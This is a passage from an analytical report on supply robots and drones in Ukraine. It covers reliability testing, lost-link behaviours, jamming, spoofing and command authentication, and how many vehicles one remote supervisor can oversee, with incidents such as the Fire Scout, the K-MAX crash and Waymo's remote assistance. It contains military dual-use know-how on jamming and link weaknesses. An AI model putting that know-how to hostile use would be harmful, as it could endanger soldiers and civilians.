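The test is also hard to pass. A robot with a true success rate of 99 percent has only a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trips without a failure, compared with 74 percent for a robot with a success rate of 99.9 percent. A manufacturer therefore needs either a machine much more reliable than the standard requires or an army willing to pay for a longer test that allows some failures.

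At the Termit's rate of 18 sorties a month, one robot would need almost 17 months to make 299 trips, and 20 robots could make them in under a month. Ukraine completes that many missions in about seven hours, but it has nearly 200 models, so each model would need about two months if they shared the work equally. Much of the driving is also remote, and a remotely driven trip is weak evidence of how well the robot would drive itself.

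The trips have to represent the conditions that the vehicle will face, and those change. Near Kupiansk, the number of missions per robot fell from 12 or more to three or four, which would make an earlier success rate useless there. Since mid-2026, Bidochko writes, Russia has also fielded jammers that flood the satellite frequencies used by Starlink terminals. A robot that had passed its test over a clear link would have to be tested again. A major software update can also make a new test necessary, even if the enemy does nothing new.

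Testers can keep some of their earlier results when the vehicle's software or the enemy's weapons change. New driving software doesn't change how often the motors overheat at the same speed and load, and a new Russian drone doesn't change how well the software recognises a ditch. If testers record the cause of each failure, they can repeat only the trials that the change affects. Ukraine's published totals don't allow this, because they leave out failures and their causes.

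## What the vehicle does when contact is lost

A vehicle that loses its link is often in perfect working order, but commands stop arriving or the operator's screen freezes. The vehicle's next actions, called its lost-link behaviour, depend on instructions that people gave it earlier.

### How links fail

A radio signal that carries video needs a fairly clear path between the two antennas, and the antenna on a small robot is only about a metre above the ground. Obstacles and terrain therefore give ground robots a much shorter control range than aerial drones, as Serhii Beskrestnov explains in *Development of unmanned ground vehicles hampered by communications*. Even on perfectly flat ground, the curve of the Earth limits the range to about

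d = 4.1 × (√h₁ + √h₂)

where d is the distance in kilometres and h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. With the robot's antenna at 1 metre and the operator's at 2 metres, the limit is about 10 km. In practice, hills, houses and tree lines cut it to a couple of kilometres, according to *SpaceX Starlink internet isn't fast enough for Ukraine's combat robots*. A repeater 150 metres up on a tethered drone sees over most of these obstacles and has a horizon some 54 km away. The team that builds such repeaters reports a range of more than 40 km.

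Ground radio could often cover the 2 to 5 km that early robots needed, but it can't cover today's routes of 15 to 20 km. Radio works even less well in built-up areas. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia's army of robots* (2026) reports that the Uran-9, an armed Russian robot, had a range of only 300 to 500 metres in Syrian towns, with interruptions of one minute to an hour and a half.

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies a receiver uses. In open air, a signal weakens with the square of the distance. If a robot is 12 km from its operator and 3 km from a jammer of equal power, the noise reaches it 16 times more strongly than the commands do. Jamming therefore tends to get worse as a robot approaches the position it is supplying. It can also break the link in only one direction, so the operator still receives video from a robot that no longer responds.

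Starlink is harder to jam because it has many satellites and they keep moving. Beskrestnov says in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia using electronic warfare against Starlink satellite communications* that Russia experimented with jamming it from the start of the full-scale war, but that Ukraine recorded no repeated mass jamming until 2026. The Russian system, Volna Kupol Garant, has eight dishes on six trailers. According to his account in Inside GNSS's *Can Russia’s Guarantor Jamming System Defeat the Starlink Mega-constellation?* (2026), each dish points at a passing satellite and jams one of the eight channels on which the satellite receives signals from terminals. A robot sends its video over those channels, so its operator would lose the picture first.

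Each jammer covers about 20 square kilometres, a circle about 5 km across, and reportedly costs $1.5 million. A robot driving straight through the middle at 10 km/h would cross it in about half an hour. Analysts who spoke to The Insider doubted Russian claims that the jammer could disable satellites, though two accepted that it works on some parts of the front. Its powerful signal also reveals its location, and Ukraine has destroyed several. Russia has used it mainly to protect the road to Crimea from attack drones, so the danger to supply robots is local so far.

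A link can also fail because of its provider. Starlink went down along the whole front on 15 September 2025 during a short global outage, according to *Starlink disruption exposes limits of Ukrainian battlefield reliance on U.S. private company* (Army Recognition, 2025). *The Race to Replace Starlink on the Battlefield* (Pultarova and Cheshire, 2026) describes how SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a register of approved terminals in February 2026, which cut off the Russian army's unregistered ones.

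Ukraine then had trouble of its own in October, when Starshield, the military version of Starlink, stopped working on anything moving faster than 100 mph (160 km/h). *What is going on with SpaceX's Starlink and Starshield in Ukraine?* reports that Elon Musk and the US government each said only the other could have ordered the limit. Ukraine reported the problem again in November, while SpaceX denied any change, according to Fakti.bg's *Critical Problem for the Ukrainian Army*. No ground robot comes near that speed, but a cargo helicopter flying at 110 knots (200 km/h) would exceed it.

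| Link | Reach | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ground radio | A couple of kilometres between low antennas | Hills, buildings, trees, jamming |
| Airborne relay | Over 40 km from a height of 150 m | Enemy fire, jamming, limited power on small drones |
| Low-orbit satellites (Starlink) | Wherever the network provides service | Rain, tree cover, vibration, local jamming, the provider's decisions |
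| Geostationary satellites | A large region | Bulky terminals, long signal delay |
| Fibre-optic cable | The length of the cable | Blasts, shrapnel and rough ground can cut it |

*UAV-Mounted Aerial Relays in Military Communications* (Al-Kamali, Chan and colleagues, 2026) favours airborne relays over fixed ones where obstacles block the signal, because airborne relays can move as conditions change. But vehicles that share a relay all lose contact if it is destroyed. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s clever fiber optic robots outwit Russian jammers* (2025) reports that Brave1 tested fibre-optic control for ground robots and found that it works "in specific scenarios".

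How much an outage matters depends on the vehicle. Al-Kamali and colleagues cite a US Defense Department standard of 99.99 percent availability for military links, which would allow less than two seconds of lost contact in a five-hour mission. In 2011 a Pentagon tester counted a Fire Scout helicopter's mission as incomplete if the link dropped for five minutes in five hours. Breaking Defense (2011) reported that Rear Admiral Bill Shannon, who ran the Navy's programme, rejected the tester's standard. During a five-minute outage, a reconnaissance helicopter high above the sea might lose only some footage, while a ground robot on an open road could catch fire.

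### Five lost-link behaviours

A vehicle usually uses a timer to detect a lost link. If no valid message arrives for a set number of seconds, the vehicle starts its lost-link behaviour. At 10 km/h, a vehicle with a five-second timer travels 14 metres before it reacts. A shorter timer reduces that distance but makes the vehicle react to every brief gap in a poor connection.

The simplest behaviour is to stop or, for an aircraft, to hover or circle. This gives the operator time to reconnect and keeps the vehicle close to its last known position. It works worst when the signal is blocked at the place where the vehicle stops. A robot that stops behind a hill, for example, may stay out of contact until someone sets up a relay or fetches it. A hovering multicopter can wait only minutes before its battery runs out.

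Returning to base suits a vehicle that has just left, since it goes back over ground it has recently crossed. But if a vehicle loses its link 14 km into a 15 km trip, it would have to drive another 16 km to finish the delivery and get home, compared with 14 km to return at once. Turning back would save only 2 km of exposure and leave the ammunition undelivered. Returning is even worse if the enemy has mined the track behind the vehicle.

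An aircraft that loses contact can land so that it doesn't fly off course or run out of fuel in the air. The worst place to land is among enemy troops, who would capture both the cargo and the aircraft. Landing can also endanger people on the ground if the software doesn't check what is below.

Continuing to the next waypoint is a compromise. The vehicle might drive another 500 metres to a treeline or hilltop where the planners expected a better signal. But if the operator had just seen a drone waiting there, and the link failed before the order to turn round got through, the vehicle would drive into the ambush.

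A vehicle that continues to its destination after losing contact can deliver during a long outage. In the worst case, the position has fallen since the vehicle left, and it delivers ammunition to the enemy because nobody can call it back. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* describes an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone over Afghanistan that did not follow its lost-link instructions and kept flying. Its operators couldn't regain control, and a crewed US fighter shot it down before it crossed the border.

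Designers can combine these behaviours, for example by having a robot wait for two minutes, back up to where the link last worked, and then head for cover. Most Ukrainian robots cannot do much of this yet. Bidochko lists the ability to continue or return after losing contact among current development priorities.

### Why stopping can be the wrong default

A vehicle that stops in the kill zone when it loses contact becomes more likely to be hit the longer it stays there, and the enemy may have jammed its link to make it stop. A self-driving taxi that loses contact can pull over and wait in little danger, though it may hold up traffic. The robot "Dream" still had a working link when it stopped near Kupiansk because of a drone. About an hour later, another attack set its cargo alight.

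Whether a robot should wait for contact to return depends on how long the outage lasts. Suppose a robot is 30 minutes from the end of its trip when the link fails. Drones destroy 30 percent of exposed robots per hour, whether the robots are moving or standing still. If the software drives the rest of the way alone, the robot also has a 15 percent chance of getting stuck.

| Length of outage | Chance of failure if the robot waits for its operator | Chance of failure if it drives on at once |
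|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 21% | 29% |
| 27 minutes | 29% | 29% |
| 90 minutes | 51% | 29% |

Waiting is better than driving on if the outage lasts less than 27 minutes. If the software's chance of getting stuck fell to 5 percent, that threshold would fall to about 9 minutes. The robot has no way to determine how long an outage will last, but the cause gives some indication. An outage caused by a hill could last indefinitely if the robot stays where it is, but moving a short way might end it. Rain can weaken a satellite link, but Ukrinform reports that snow, rain and fog also keep many enemy drones on the ground, which makes waiting safer. Jamming is more worrying because it shows that the enemy is active nearby. A receiver can often distinguish jamming from a blocked signal because jamming raises the noise level, while a hill only weakens the signal.

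Whether the robot should stop also depends on its surroundings. Under trees, it may be safer standing still than moving, because movement draws attention. A useful lost-link plan would therefore mark where along the route the robot may stop and where it should keep going until it reaches cover. Crews would have to update those marks as trees burn down and drone activity changes.

Stopping also puts the cargo at risk. If a robot carrying 250 kg of ammunition halts within reach of Russian infantry, they may be able to take the load, the radio and a record of the route. Sending soldiers to recover the robot before that happens puts those soldiers in danger.

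### The Fire Scout over Maryland, August 2010

On 2 August 2010, an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter weighing up to 3,150 pounds (1,430 kg), took off from Naval Air Station Patuxent River in Maryland on a routine test flight. It was supposed to fly a programmed route over Webster Field, an annex of the base. FlightGlobal (2010) reported that the operators lost contact about 75 minutes after take-off. The lost-link program should have brought the helicopter straight back to land, but a Navy spokesman said this "did not happen as planned", according to AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace*.

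The helicopter flew 23 miles (37 km) north-north-west instead, into restricted airspace around Washington. The Navy said it was about 40 miles (65 km) from the city, according to CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*. Its transponder, a device that identifies an aircraft on radar, signalled to air traffic controllers that the helicopter had lost communications, and the Navy stayed in touch with the civil aviation authorities. The operators switched to a second control station, regained contact and landed the helicopter at Webster Field. CBS News reports that contact was lost for about 20 minutes, while ASIS International's *The Trouble with UAVs* (2011) gives roughly 30. The Navy later acknowledged that the Defense Department had considered sending fighters to shoot the helicopter down.

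The Navy blamed a software anomaly. According to The Register, the helicopter had apparently received a command just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the command made it abandon the routine and fly on. The Navy restricted flights and modified the software.

The MQ-8B fleet had flown about 1,000 hours without a similar incident, but that record is weak evidence about a routine that runs only when the link fails. If the helicopters had lost their links once every 50 hours, they would have run the routine about 20 times, and 20 successes would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that it works at least 86 percent of the time. A tester who just switched off the transmitter might also have missed the fault, because it depended on a command arriving at a particular moment. Testers need to break the link halfway through a command, restore it for a second and break it again,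 because a jammed link can behave that way for minutes.

The Fire Scout's data link remained a weak point after the repair. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, recommended in 2011 that the Navy improve the reliability of both the aircraft and the link before using the system widely.

### Two evacuations near Pokrovsk

In March 2026 a Ukrainian soldier named Artem stepped on a mine and lost his foot while moving between two positions about 900 metres apart on the Pokrovsk front. Other soldiers gave him first aid and took him to a dugout. Mines and enemy fire ruled out an ordinary vehicle, so the 25th Airborne Brigade sent a Bizon robot carrying a casualty capsule on a route of 12 km each way. Levytska (2026) describes the evacuation, based on the brigade's account, in *Ground robotic system carrying wounded soldier survives FPV strike, fighter successfully evacuated*.

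The robot collected Artem and covered about half the route back. Its crew then received an order to hide it because so many drones were in the sky. But nets along both sides of the road made it hard to turn off into the forest, so the crew stopped the robot on the road. An attack drone hit it there. For 10 or 15 minutes nobody could reach Artem, and his commander thought he was dead. The crew needed to launch a drone to find out whether he was alive.

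A few minutes later Artem phoned to say he was alive and had no new wounds. ArmyInform's *Paratroopers rescued a severely wounded comrade near Pokrovsk* (2026) explains that the strike had cut the voice link to the capsule. He had climbed out and reached a position of the neighbouring 68th Brigade, whose soldiers took him the rest of the way. The operation took about 12 hours, and doctors amputated what remained of his right foot.

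The robot carried Artem only about halfway, although Bidochko's shorter account suggests that it made the full journey. He survived because he was lucky, could move with one foot and had soldiers nearby. Neither detailed account mentions the robot using a lost-link behaviour, so the case is weak evidence about what such software can do. It is better evidence of how dangerous stopping can be, even when people choose it. A robot that had stopped automatically on that road would have been just as easy to hit.

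Another robot on the same front, a Zmiy, lost contact for much longer while evacuating a wounded soldier. In October 2025 Ukraine's government released video of it carrying the soldier through shellfire, a mine explosion, a drone strike and small-arms fire. RoverTech, which makes the Zmiy, said the fire broke contact for an hour and a half before the crew restored the link and brought the soldier to medics, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian robot survives artillery, mines and FPVs to save wounded soldier* (2025). The company didn't say what the robot did during the outage. Its armour probably gave the crew time that a lighter robot would not have, though armour also adds weight and cost.

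### False positions and false commands

An enemy can interfere with satellite navigation as well as the control link. Navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can overpower them. Jamming leaves the vehicle without a position. Spoofing, the transmission of false navigation signals, gives it a wrong position, and a vehicle that relies on the false signal will steer off its route without detecting the error.

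Spoofing is most dangerous when the link is lost. An operator watching video may notice that the road on the screen doesn't match the position on the map. Without an operator, the vehicle needs another check, such as estimating its position by counting the turns of its wheels. If that estimate drifts by 2 percent of the distance travelled, it is 100 metres out after 5 km. That is accurate enough to expose a large false shift in the satellite position, but to stay on a narrow track the vehicle also needs cameras or lidar. An aircraft that returns by satellite navigation alone when it loses its link has no such check.

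To hijack a vehicle, an attacker has to send commands that it accepts as genuine. The usual defence is to attach a code to each command, calculated with a secret key that the vehicle and control station share. Each command also carries a number that lets the vehicle reject a command an attacker has recorded and sent again. An enemy who captures a stranded vehicle may obtain its key, so each vehicle should have a different key that operators can cancel.

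Attackers can also deceive users instead of machines. After Russian troops lost Starlink, Ukrainian hackers posed as intermediaries who could register the troops' terminals. Pultarova and Cheshire report that the Russians sent money and their locations, and that Ukraine later used the locations for drone and missile strikes.

### What lost links mean for each view

Requiring a person to control every vehicle means accepting that control will sometimes be interrupted. The best response is to use links with different weaknesses. A hill that blocks a radio link, for example, may not block a satellite link. If each link fails independently 5 percent of the time, both will be down for an average of only 45 seconds in a five-hour trip, compared with 15 minutes for either one alone. But a drone strike can destroy both antennas, and an army may lose every link of one type at once.

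The Russian army's experience shows that constant control keeps operators out of danger only while a long-range link works. The Ukrainian pilot of "Dream" steered it from 40 km away. After Russia lost Starlink, soldiers with handheld controls walked near many of its robots, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s ground drones lost Starlink*, and Ukrainska Pravda found isolated cases of operators riding on the machines. According to an internal Russian document, each robot travelled an average of 3 km per week. Constant control remains reasonable for short routes, for routes within reach of a fibre cable, and where a robot can safely wait in cover.

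A supervised vehicle handles short outages better than a remotely driven one, because the software is already driving when the link fails. But the supervisor can't correct a mistake during the outage, so the army has to trust the software for at least that long. Fallback rules that make the vehicle wait for a person, such as stopping at every obstacle, again leave it standing still in the open.

The danger of stopping supports the third view most, but mainly for driving alone over limited stretches. A robot that can drive itself 5 km could cross the whole area that one Volna Kupol Garant can jam, and one that can reach the next treeline could avoid waiting on the road. A robot needs to finish the delivery alone only where the enemy can jam the entire last part of the route, and there it must also recognise when it should not deliver. The Fire Scout's error is a warning for this view in particular,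 because a vehicle out of contact depends entirely on software that its owners may seldom have seen at work.

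## Whether a remote operator can step in in time, and for how many vehicles

To prevent a failure, the supervisor of an autonomous robot or helicopter must notice the problem, work out what is wrong and act before the vehicle comes to harm. Even with a working link, there may not be enough time.

### The K-MAX crash of 5 June 2013

On 5 June 2013 a K-MAX was delivering a 2,000-pound (900 kg) sling load of supplies to Marines near Camp Leatherneck in southern Afghanistan, flying itself to a programmed location. On the approach to the landing zone it met a tailwind that the forecast had not predicted, according to Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 156603* (2013). Helicopters normally approach against the wind, because the oncoming air gives the rotors extra lift as the aircraft slows down. A tailwind removes that extra lift, and a heavy sling load can swing and pull the aircraft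 about. The K-MAX, worth $11.1 million, went out of control and crashed.

In the first official account of the crash, Captain Matthew Beers, a Marine spokesman, said the helicopter had been making its delivery "without the input of a UAV pilot", according to KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan*. News stories took this to rule out pilot error. *Unmanned Helo Crashes in Afghanistan. Not Pilot Error*, a post on the blog Christian Fighter Pilot, noted that editors later removed that conclusion and that people take part in several stages of an unmanned flight.

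The investigators disagreed with the first account and concluded that the crash was preventable. LexLeader's *K-MAX Crash Details* summarises their report, which The Washington Post obtained in 2014 through a freedom-of-information request. The investigators found that the pilots monitoring the flight did not react quickly enough to the unexpected wind. They also found that people on the ground should have given the pilots an updated weather report and warned them that the helicopter was out of control, but did neither.

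Both supporters and opponents of constant human control can use this case. The software flew the aircraft into a wind that nobody had planned for, and it needed a person to break off the approach. Academy of Model Aeronautics' *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013), from an American hobbyists' association, within days questioned the safety of autonomous flight without a pilot in the loop to intervene. But the K-MAX did have pilots who could intervene, and relying on them was part of what failed. A simple rule to abandon any approach with too strong a tailwind might have worked better, since an aircraft can estimate the wind by comparing its airspeed with its ground speed. However, someone has to think of such a rule beforehand, and the next unexpected problem may be something other than wind.

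The case raises the most doubt about loose supervision, in which software flies the helicopter and people are only available to step in. The pilots at the controls had a poorer view than the people at the landing zone, who could see the helicopter but not control it. Pilots who reacted faster might also have struggled. A year earlier, the first detachment had complained that the interface gave trained operators too little control.

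How operators share information can greatly affect how well they follow events and how quickly they work. In *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026), eight pairs of operators controlled robots under three arrangements. When the researchers froze the task and asked what was happening, pairs who sat together and shared one interface answered 91.1 percent of the questions correctly. The score fell to 80.0 percent when they shared the interface from separate places, and to 69.3 percent when they sat together but used individual interfaces. Sitting together with a shared interface also saved about 59 seconds compared with working apart, and 92 seconds compared with using individual interfaces. The sample was small, but the differences were large. For a supply flight, the obvious improvement is to give the pilot and the people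 at the landing zone the same live picture and an open voice channel.

### Why watching is hard

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why operators like these often fail. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave the parts they could not automate to the operator. The operator must take over in the hardest situations, but is out of practice because the machine does the routine work. Until then, the operator has to watch for rare faults, which people do badly.

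In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a plain dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour. A ground robot takes two hours to cover 20 km at 10 km/h, so its supervisor would be past the half-hour mark for three quarters of the trip.

Supervisors find it harder to stay alert when better software means that little goes wrong. The K-MAX crashed once in more than 1,950 sorties. At six sorties a night, that is one crash in about 325 nights, so a Marine on a six-month tour would probably never see one and would have little reason to expect trouble on any particular approach. Practising emergencies in a simulator would help supervisors keep their skills, and shorter shifts would help them stay alert. Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues (2021) note in *Updating our understanding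 of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* that both too little work and too much can reduce vigilance. A person supervising three vehicles might therefore watch more carefully than a person supervising one that almost never needs help.

The kind of vehicle a supervisor is watching also matters. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) had 18 people monitor a simulated self-driving car and a simulated drone. Each trial began with about ten seconds of uneventful travel. Then up to three other vehicles closed in at 15 metres a second from about 50 metres away, leaving just over three seconds before they reached a hovering drone. Participants had four camera views, a vest that vibrated on the side of the danger, or both. They each completed 18 trials, and reported the hazards without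 having to steer.

Participants rated their awareness lower and their workload higher with the drone than with the car. The vest improved their awareness ratings without adding to their workload, even when the screens were off. Hazards could come from 14 positions around the drone, including above and below it, but only eight around the car, so the difference between the vehicles may reflect crowded airspace more than flight itself. A cargo helicopter over open country would have less traffic around it. The ratings also measure only how aware participants felt, and the trials were too short for anyone's attention to wander. In the simulator, the position of every hazard was always available, but a real vest could warn only of dangers that the vehicle's sensors had detected. Software that has detected an attack drone could start evading it without waiting for the supervisor.

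### How long it takes to understand and act

Most research on taking over from automation concerns drivers sitting in partly automated cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review, found that the mean takeover times in different studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were doing another task, especially a mentally demanding one.

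A fast response can still be a poor one. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven. Another study found that drivers were most aware of the situation with 16 to 30 seconds' warning.

A remote operator who has been dealing with another vehicle starts with less information than any of these drivers, because a driver who looks up from a tablet has at least felt the car turn and heard the traffic. Mutzenich and colleagues collected results showing how much longer it can take to understand a scene than to grab the controls. The table also shows how far a ground robot that kept moving at 10 km/h would travel in that time.

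| Task | Time | Distance at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Take over a car (average of many studies) | 2.7 s | 8 m |
| Take over a car after using a tablet | 5–8 s | 14–22 m |
| Watch a traffic video well enough to reproduce the positions of the cars | 7–20 s | 19–56 m |
| Understand why an off-road robot needs help, when it names the fault | 29 s | 81 m |
| Understand why an off-road robot needs help, when it doesn't | 162 s | 450 m |

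The last two rows, from field trials of semi-autonomous vehicles on several kinds of terrain, are the closest to military resupply. The shorter time applied when the robot reported why its plan had failed, for example because the ground was too bumpy. Without an explanation, the operator also had to work out what was wrong, and took more than five times as long. Interfaces and cameras have improved since those trials, so a modern operator may be quicker.

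A robot that requests help has usually stopped, so the delay doesn't make it crash, but waiting leaves it exposed to attack. Suppose again that drones destroy 30 percent of exposed robots per hour. A single wait of 162 seconds carries a 1.6 percent chance of loss. If a robot stops ten times on a trip, the waits add up to 27 minutes and the chance of loss during them is 15 percent. If it reports the fault each time and the operator needs only 29 seconds, the chance falls to 3 percent. Software that can identify an obstacle, such as a tree across the track, is therefore useful even if it can't find a way round it.

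Operators can also misunderstand a vehicle's situation when they are under no time pressure. Mutzenich and colleagues describe an operator at a robot rescue competition in 2002 who turned the robot's camera 90 degrees to the left to look at something and forgot to turn it back. Thinking the camera was pointing straight ahead, he drove the robot into the crowd. Their suggestions include showing the operator a short recording of the moments before the request and a map with the vehicle's position. But each extra display takes time to read, so designers have to choose what an operator needs first.

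AACUS gave a Marine about 20 seconds to consider another landing spot. That may be enough for someone standing at the landing zone, who already knows where the people, vehicles and wires are. Someone at a distant base who has just switched from another aircraft would need much of that time to understand the situation.

### What remote staff do for driverless taxis

Driverless taxi companies now provide evidence on a much larger scale. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about one agent for every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The agents answer questions from the software when it is unsure, but they don't watch the cars, and the software can reject their answers.

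Request-based help avoids most of the vigilance problem, because nobody has to watch a screen for a rare fault. But the vehicle has to detect that it needs help. A K-MAX that could request help would have crashed in the same way unless its software had identified the tailwind as dangerous. Request-based help therefore works better for a vehicle blocked by a fallen tree than for one driving towards a mine it has not detected.

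A remote operator can also give a wrong answer that leads a safely stopped vehicle to drive on. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, according to the preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt.

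*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on a 2026 inquiry into seven driverless-vehicle companies, uses that incident to question the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice. The average one-way delay between vehicle and agent ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds among the companies that gave figures, and one reported a worst case of 500 milliseconds. Such delays matter most at Tesla, whose staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph (16 km/h), faster than many Ukrainian robots travel.

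All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) gives an older figure for Cruise, a former rival of Waymo, whose cars triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week. At Cruise's rate, each of Waymo's 70 agents would receive a new request every 26 to 53 seconds, day and night. Waymo's cars probably need help less often than that, but outsiders can't calculate the rate, which an army would most want to know before copying the arrangement.

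### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of vehicles one person can supervise without neglecting any. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah, developed the measure in the early 2000s. The usual formula is

fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

where NT (neglect time) is how long a vehicle can be left alone and IT (interaction time) is how long it then needs the operator's attention. If a robot can drive for 20 minutes alone and then needs five minutes of help, the operator can help four other robots during those 20 minutes, so the fan-out is five.

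In the Lava regiment's October mission, the software drove 18.6 km and the operator 1.4 km. If the robot moved at a constant speed, the times are in the same ratio as the distances, and the fan-out is 18.6 ÷ 1.4 + 1, or about 14. That estimate is generous, and if the operator drove the difficult stretch at half the software's speed, the fan-out would drop to between seven and eight.

The basic formula also assumes that help begins at once. Mary Cummings, whose proposals for certifying weapons appear above, and other researchers added waiting time, WT:

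fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

A vehicle waits while its operator notices the request, finishes with another vehicle and works out what is happening. Even without a queue, the time spent working out what is happening can sharply reduce the fan-out. The table applies the 29 and 162 seconds from the off-road trials to the Lava mission, assuming a constant speed of 10 km/h and different numbers of takeovers.

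| Takeovers in 20 km | Time to understand each one | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | None | 14.3 |
| 1 | 29 s | 13.6 |
| 1 | 162 s | 11.1 |
| 10 | 29 s | 9.4 |
| 10 | 162 s | 4.2 |

At the mission's 93 percent figure, one person might be able to supervise 14 robots or only four, depending on how many takeovers there were. An army that wants each operator to supervise more robots should therefore try to combine short interruptions into fewer, longer ones. For example, an operator might drive the whole last kilometre instead of correcting the robot at ten separate craters.

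Field trials have produced numbers smaller than 14. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, concluded from trials in arid and wooded terrain that one operator could control two semi-autonomous off-road vehicles. The software has improved a great deal since. Biggie, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments*, describe a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which robots searched tunnels and caves for objects such as backpacks and phones. The rules allowed each team one human supervisor. The University of Colorado's team sent in two wheeled and two four-legged robots for an hour, and its supervisor took low-level control only five times, or once per 48 minutes of robot time.

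Those robots coped well with lost links because they kept exploring on their own when out of range. But no enemy was hunting them, and if one got stuck, the team lost points rather than a load of ammunition, so the supervisor could leave one robot waiting while dealing with another. In the kill zone, the acceptable wait may be much shorter, which would lower the fan-out.

### When several vehicles need help at once

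Fan-out is an average that assumes requests arrive one after another. It doesn't show how many extra people the other N − 1 vehicles need when an operator takes over one of N. *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote operators dealing with parallel requests from automated vehicles, cites this question from earlier work.

Suppose that each robot needs help 7 percent of the time, as in the Lava mission, and that the robots' problems are independent of one another. With n robots, the share of the time when two or more need help is

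1 − 0.93ⁿ − n × 0.07 × 0.93ⁿ⁻¹

Here 0.93ⁿ is the chance that no robot needs help, and the last term is the chance that exactly one does.

| Robots per operator | Share of time when two or more need help | Chance that a robot needing help has at least one competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5% | 7% |
| 5 | 4% | 25% |
| 10 | 15% | 48% |
| 14 | 26% | 61% |

The last column matters more to the soldiers waiting for the cargo. With 14 robots, two or more need help at once only about a quarter of the time, but when one robot needs help, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one other does too. Fourteen robots that each need help 7 percent of the time would also take up 98 percent of one operator's attention. Overlaps would be more common in practice than the table shows, because a robot that has to wait may still need help when later requests arrive. Five robots per operator looks much more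 realistic than 14, even under these favourable assumptions.

Dispatchers can prevent some of the overlaps, when two or more robots need the operator at once. If every robot needs a driver for the last 1.4 km, which takes 8.4 minutes at 10 km/h, sending the robots out at least ten minutes apart lets one operator drive each of them in turn. This works for difficulties at known places, such as a ruined village or the approach to a dugout, but not for unexpected ones.

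The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that robots run into problems independently. Jamming affects every robot in the area at once, and so can heavy rain, a wave of drones or a fault in shared software. If five robots had independent problems 7 percent of the time, all five would need help at once only about 0.0002 percent of the time, or less than two minutes in a year of continuous operation. If a jammer affects all five for 2 percent of the time, they all need help at once for almost half an hour a day. The operator can't help while the link is down, and when it returns, all five robots may request help at once.

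On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and caused a spike in requests for remote help from Waymo's civilian robotaxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for answers in streets already jammed with traffic. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, which threatened the cars' connection to the remote agents. Waymo paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

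Some of the stranded cars were blocking one another. According to a commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, an operator may have to free cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Supply robots on a single track have the same problem. If the first of five robots stops at a crater, the four behind it stop too, and the operator gets five requests for help when only the first robot needs it. The interface should therefore show which robot is blocking the others.

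Waymo responded by giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. This reduced the demand for supervisors by letting the software decide more. An army might do the same, for example by letting robots cross minor roads without an operator's approval during an air attack. Each such rule moves a supervised fleet closer to unsupervised operation when conditions are worst.

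### Sharing supervisors between units

A group of supervisors can also deal with overlapping requests by sharing a large number of vehicles, so that whoever is free answers next. Hickert and colleagues studied this for self-driving cars joining motorways. They used traffic data for 1 August 2018 to reconstruct a full day on the interstates of three Californian counties, with 1,097 points where vehicles have to merge. In the simulation, a self-driving car needed a human supervisor only if it and another vehicle could both reach the merge point within five seconds.

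In Los Angeles County, with a quarter of the traffic self-driving, 32 supervisors were needed at the busiest moment of the day and about eight on average. One supervisor per self-driving car would have required 5,067. When the cars also shared their planned paths and moved aside for one another, 25 supervisors were enough. In every case the study examined, these cooperating cars needed over 99 percent fewer supervisors than if each car had its own.

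To choose the size of a team, Hickert and colleagues used a standard result from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The share of requests that find every supervisor busy is

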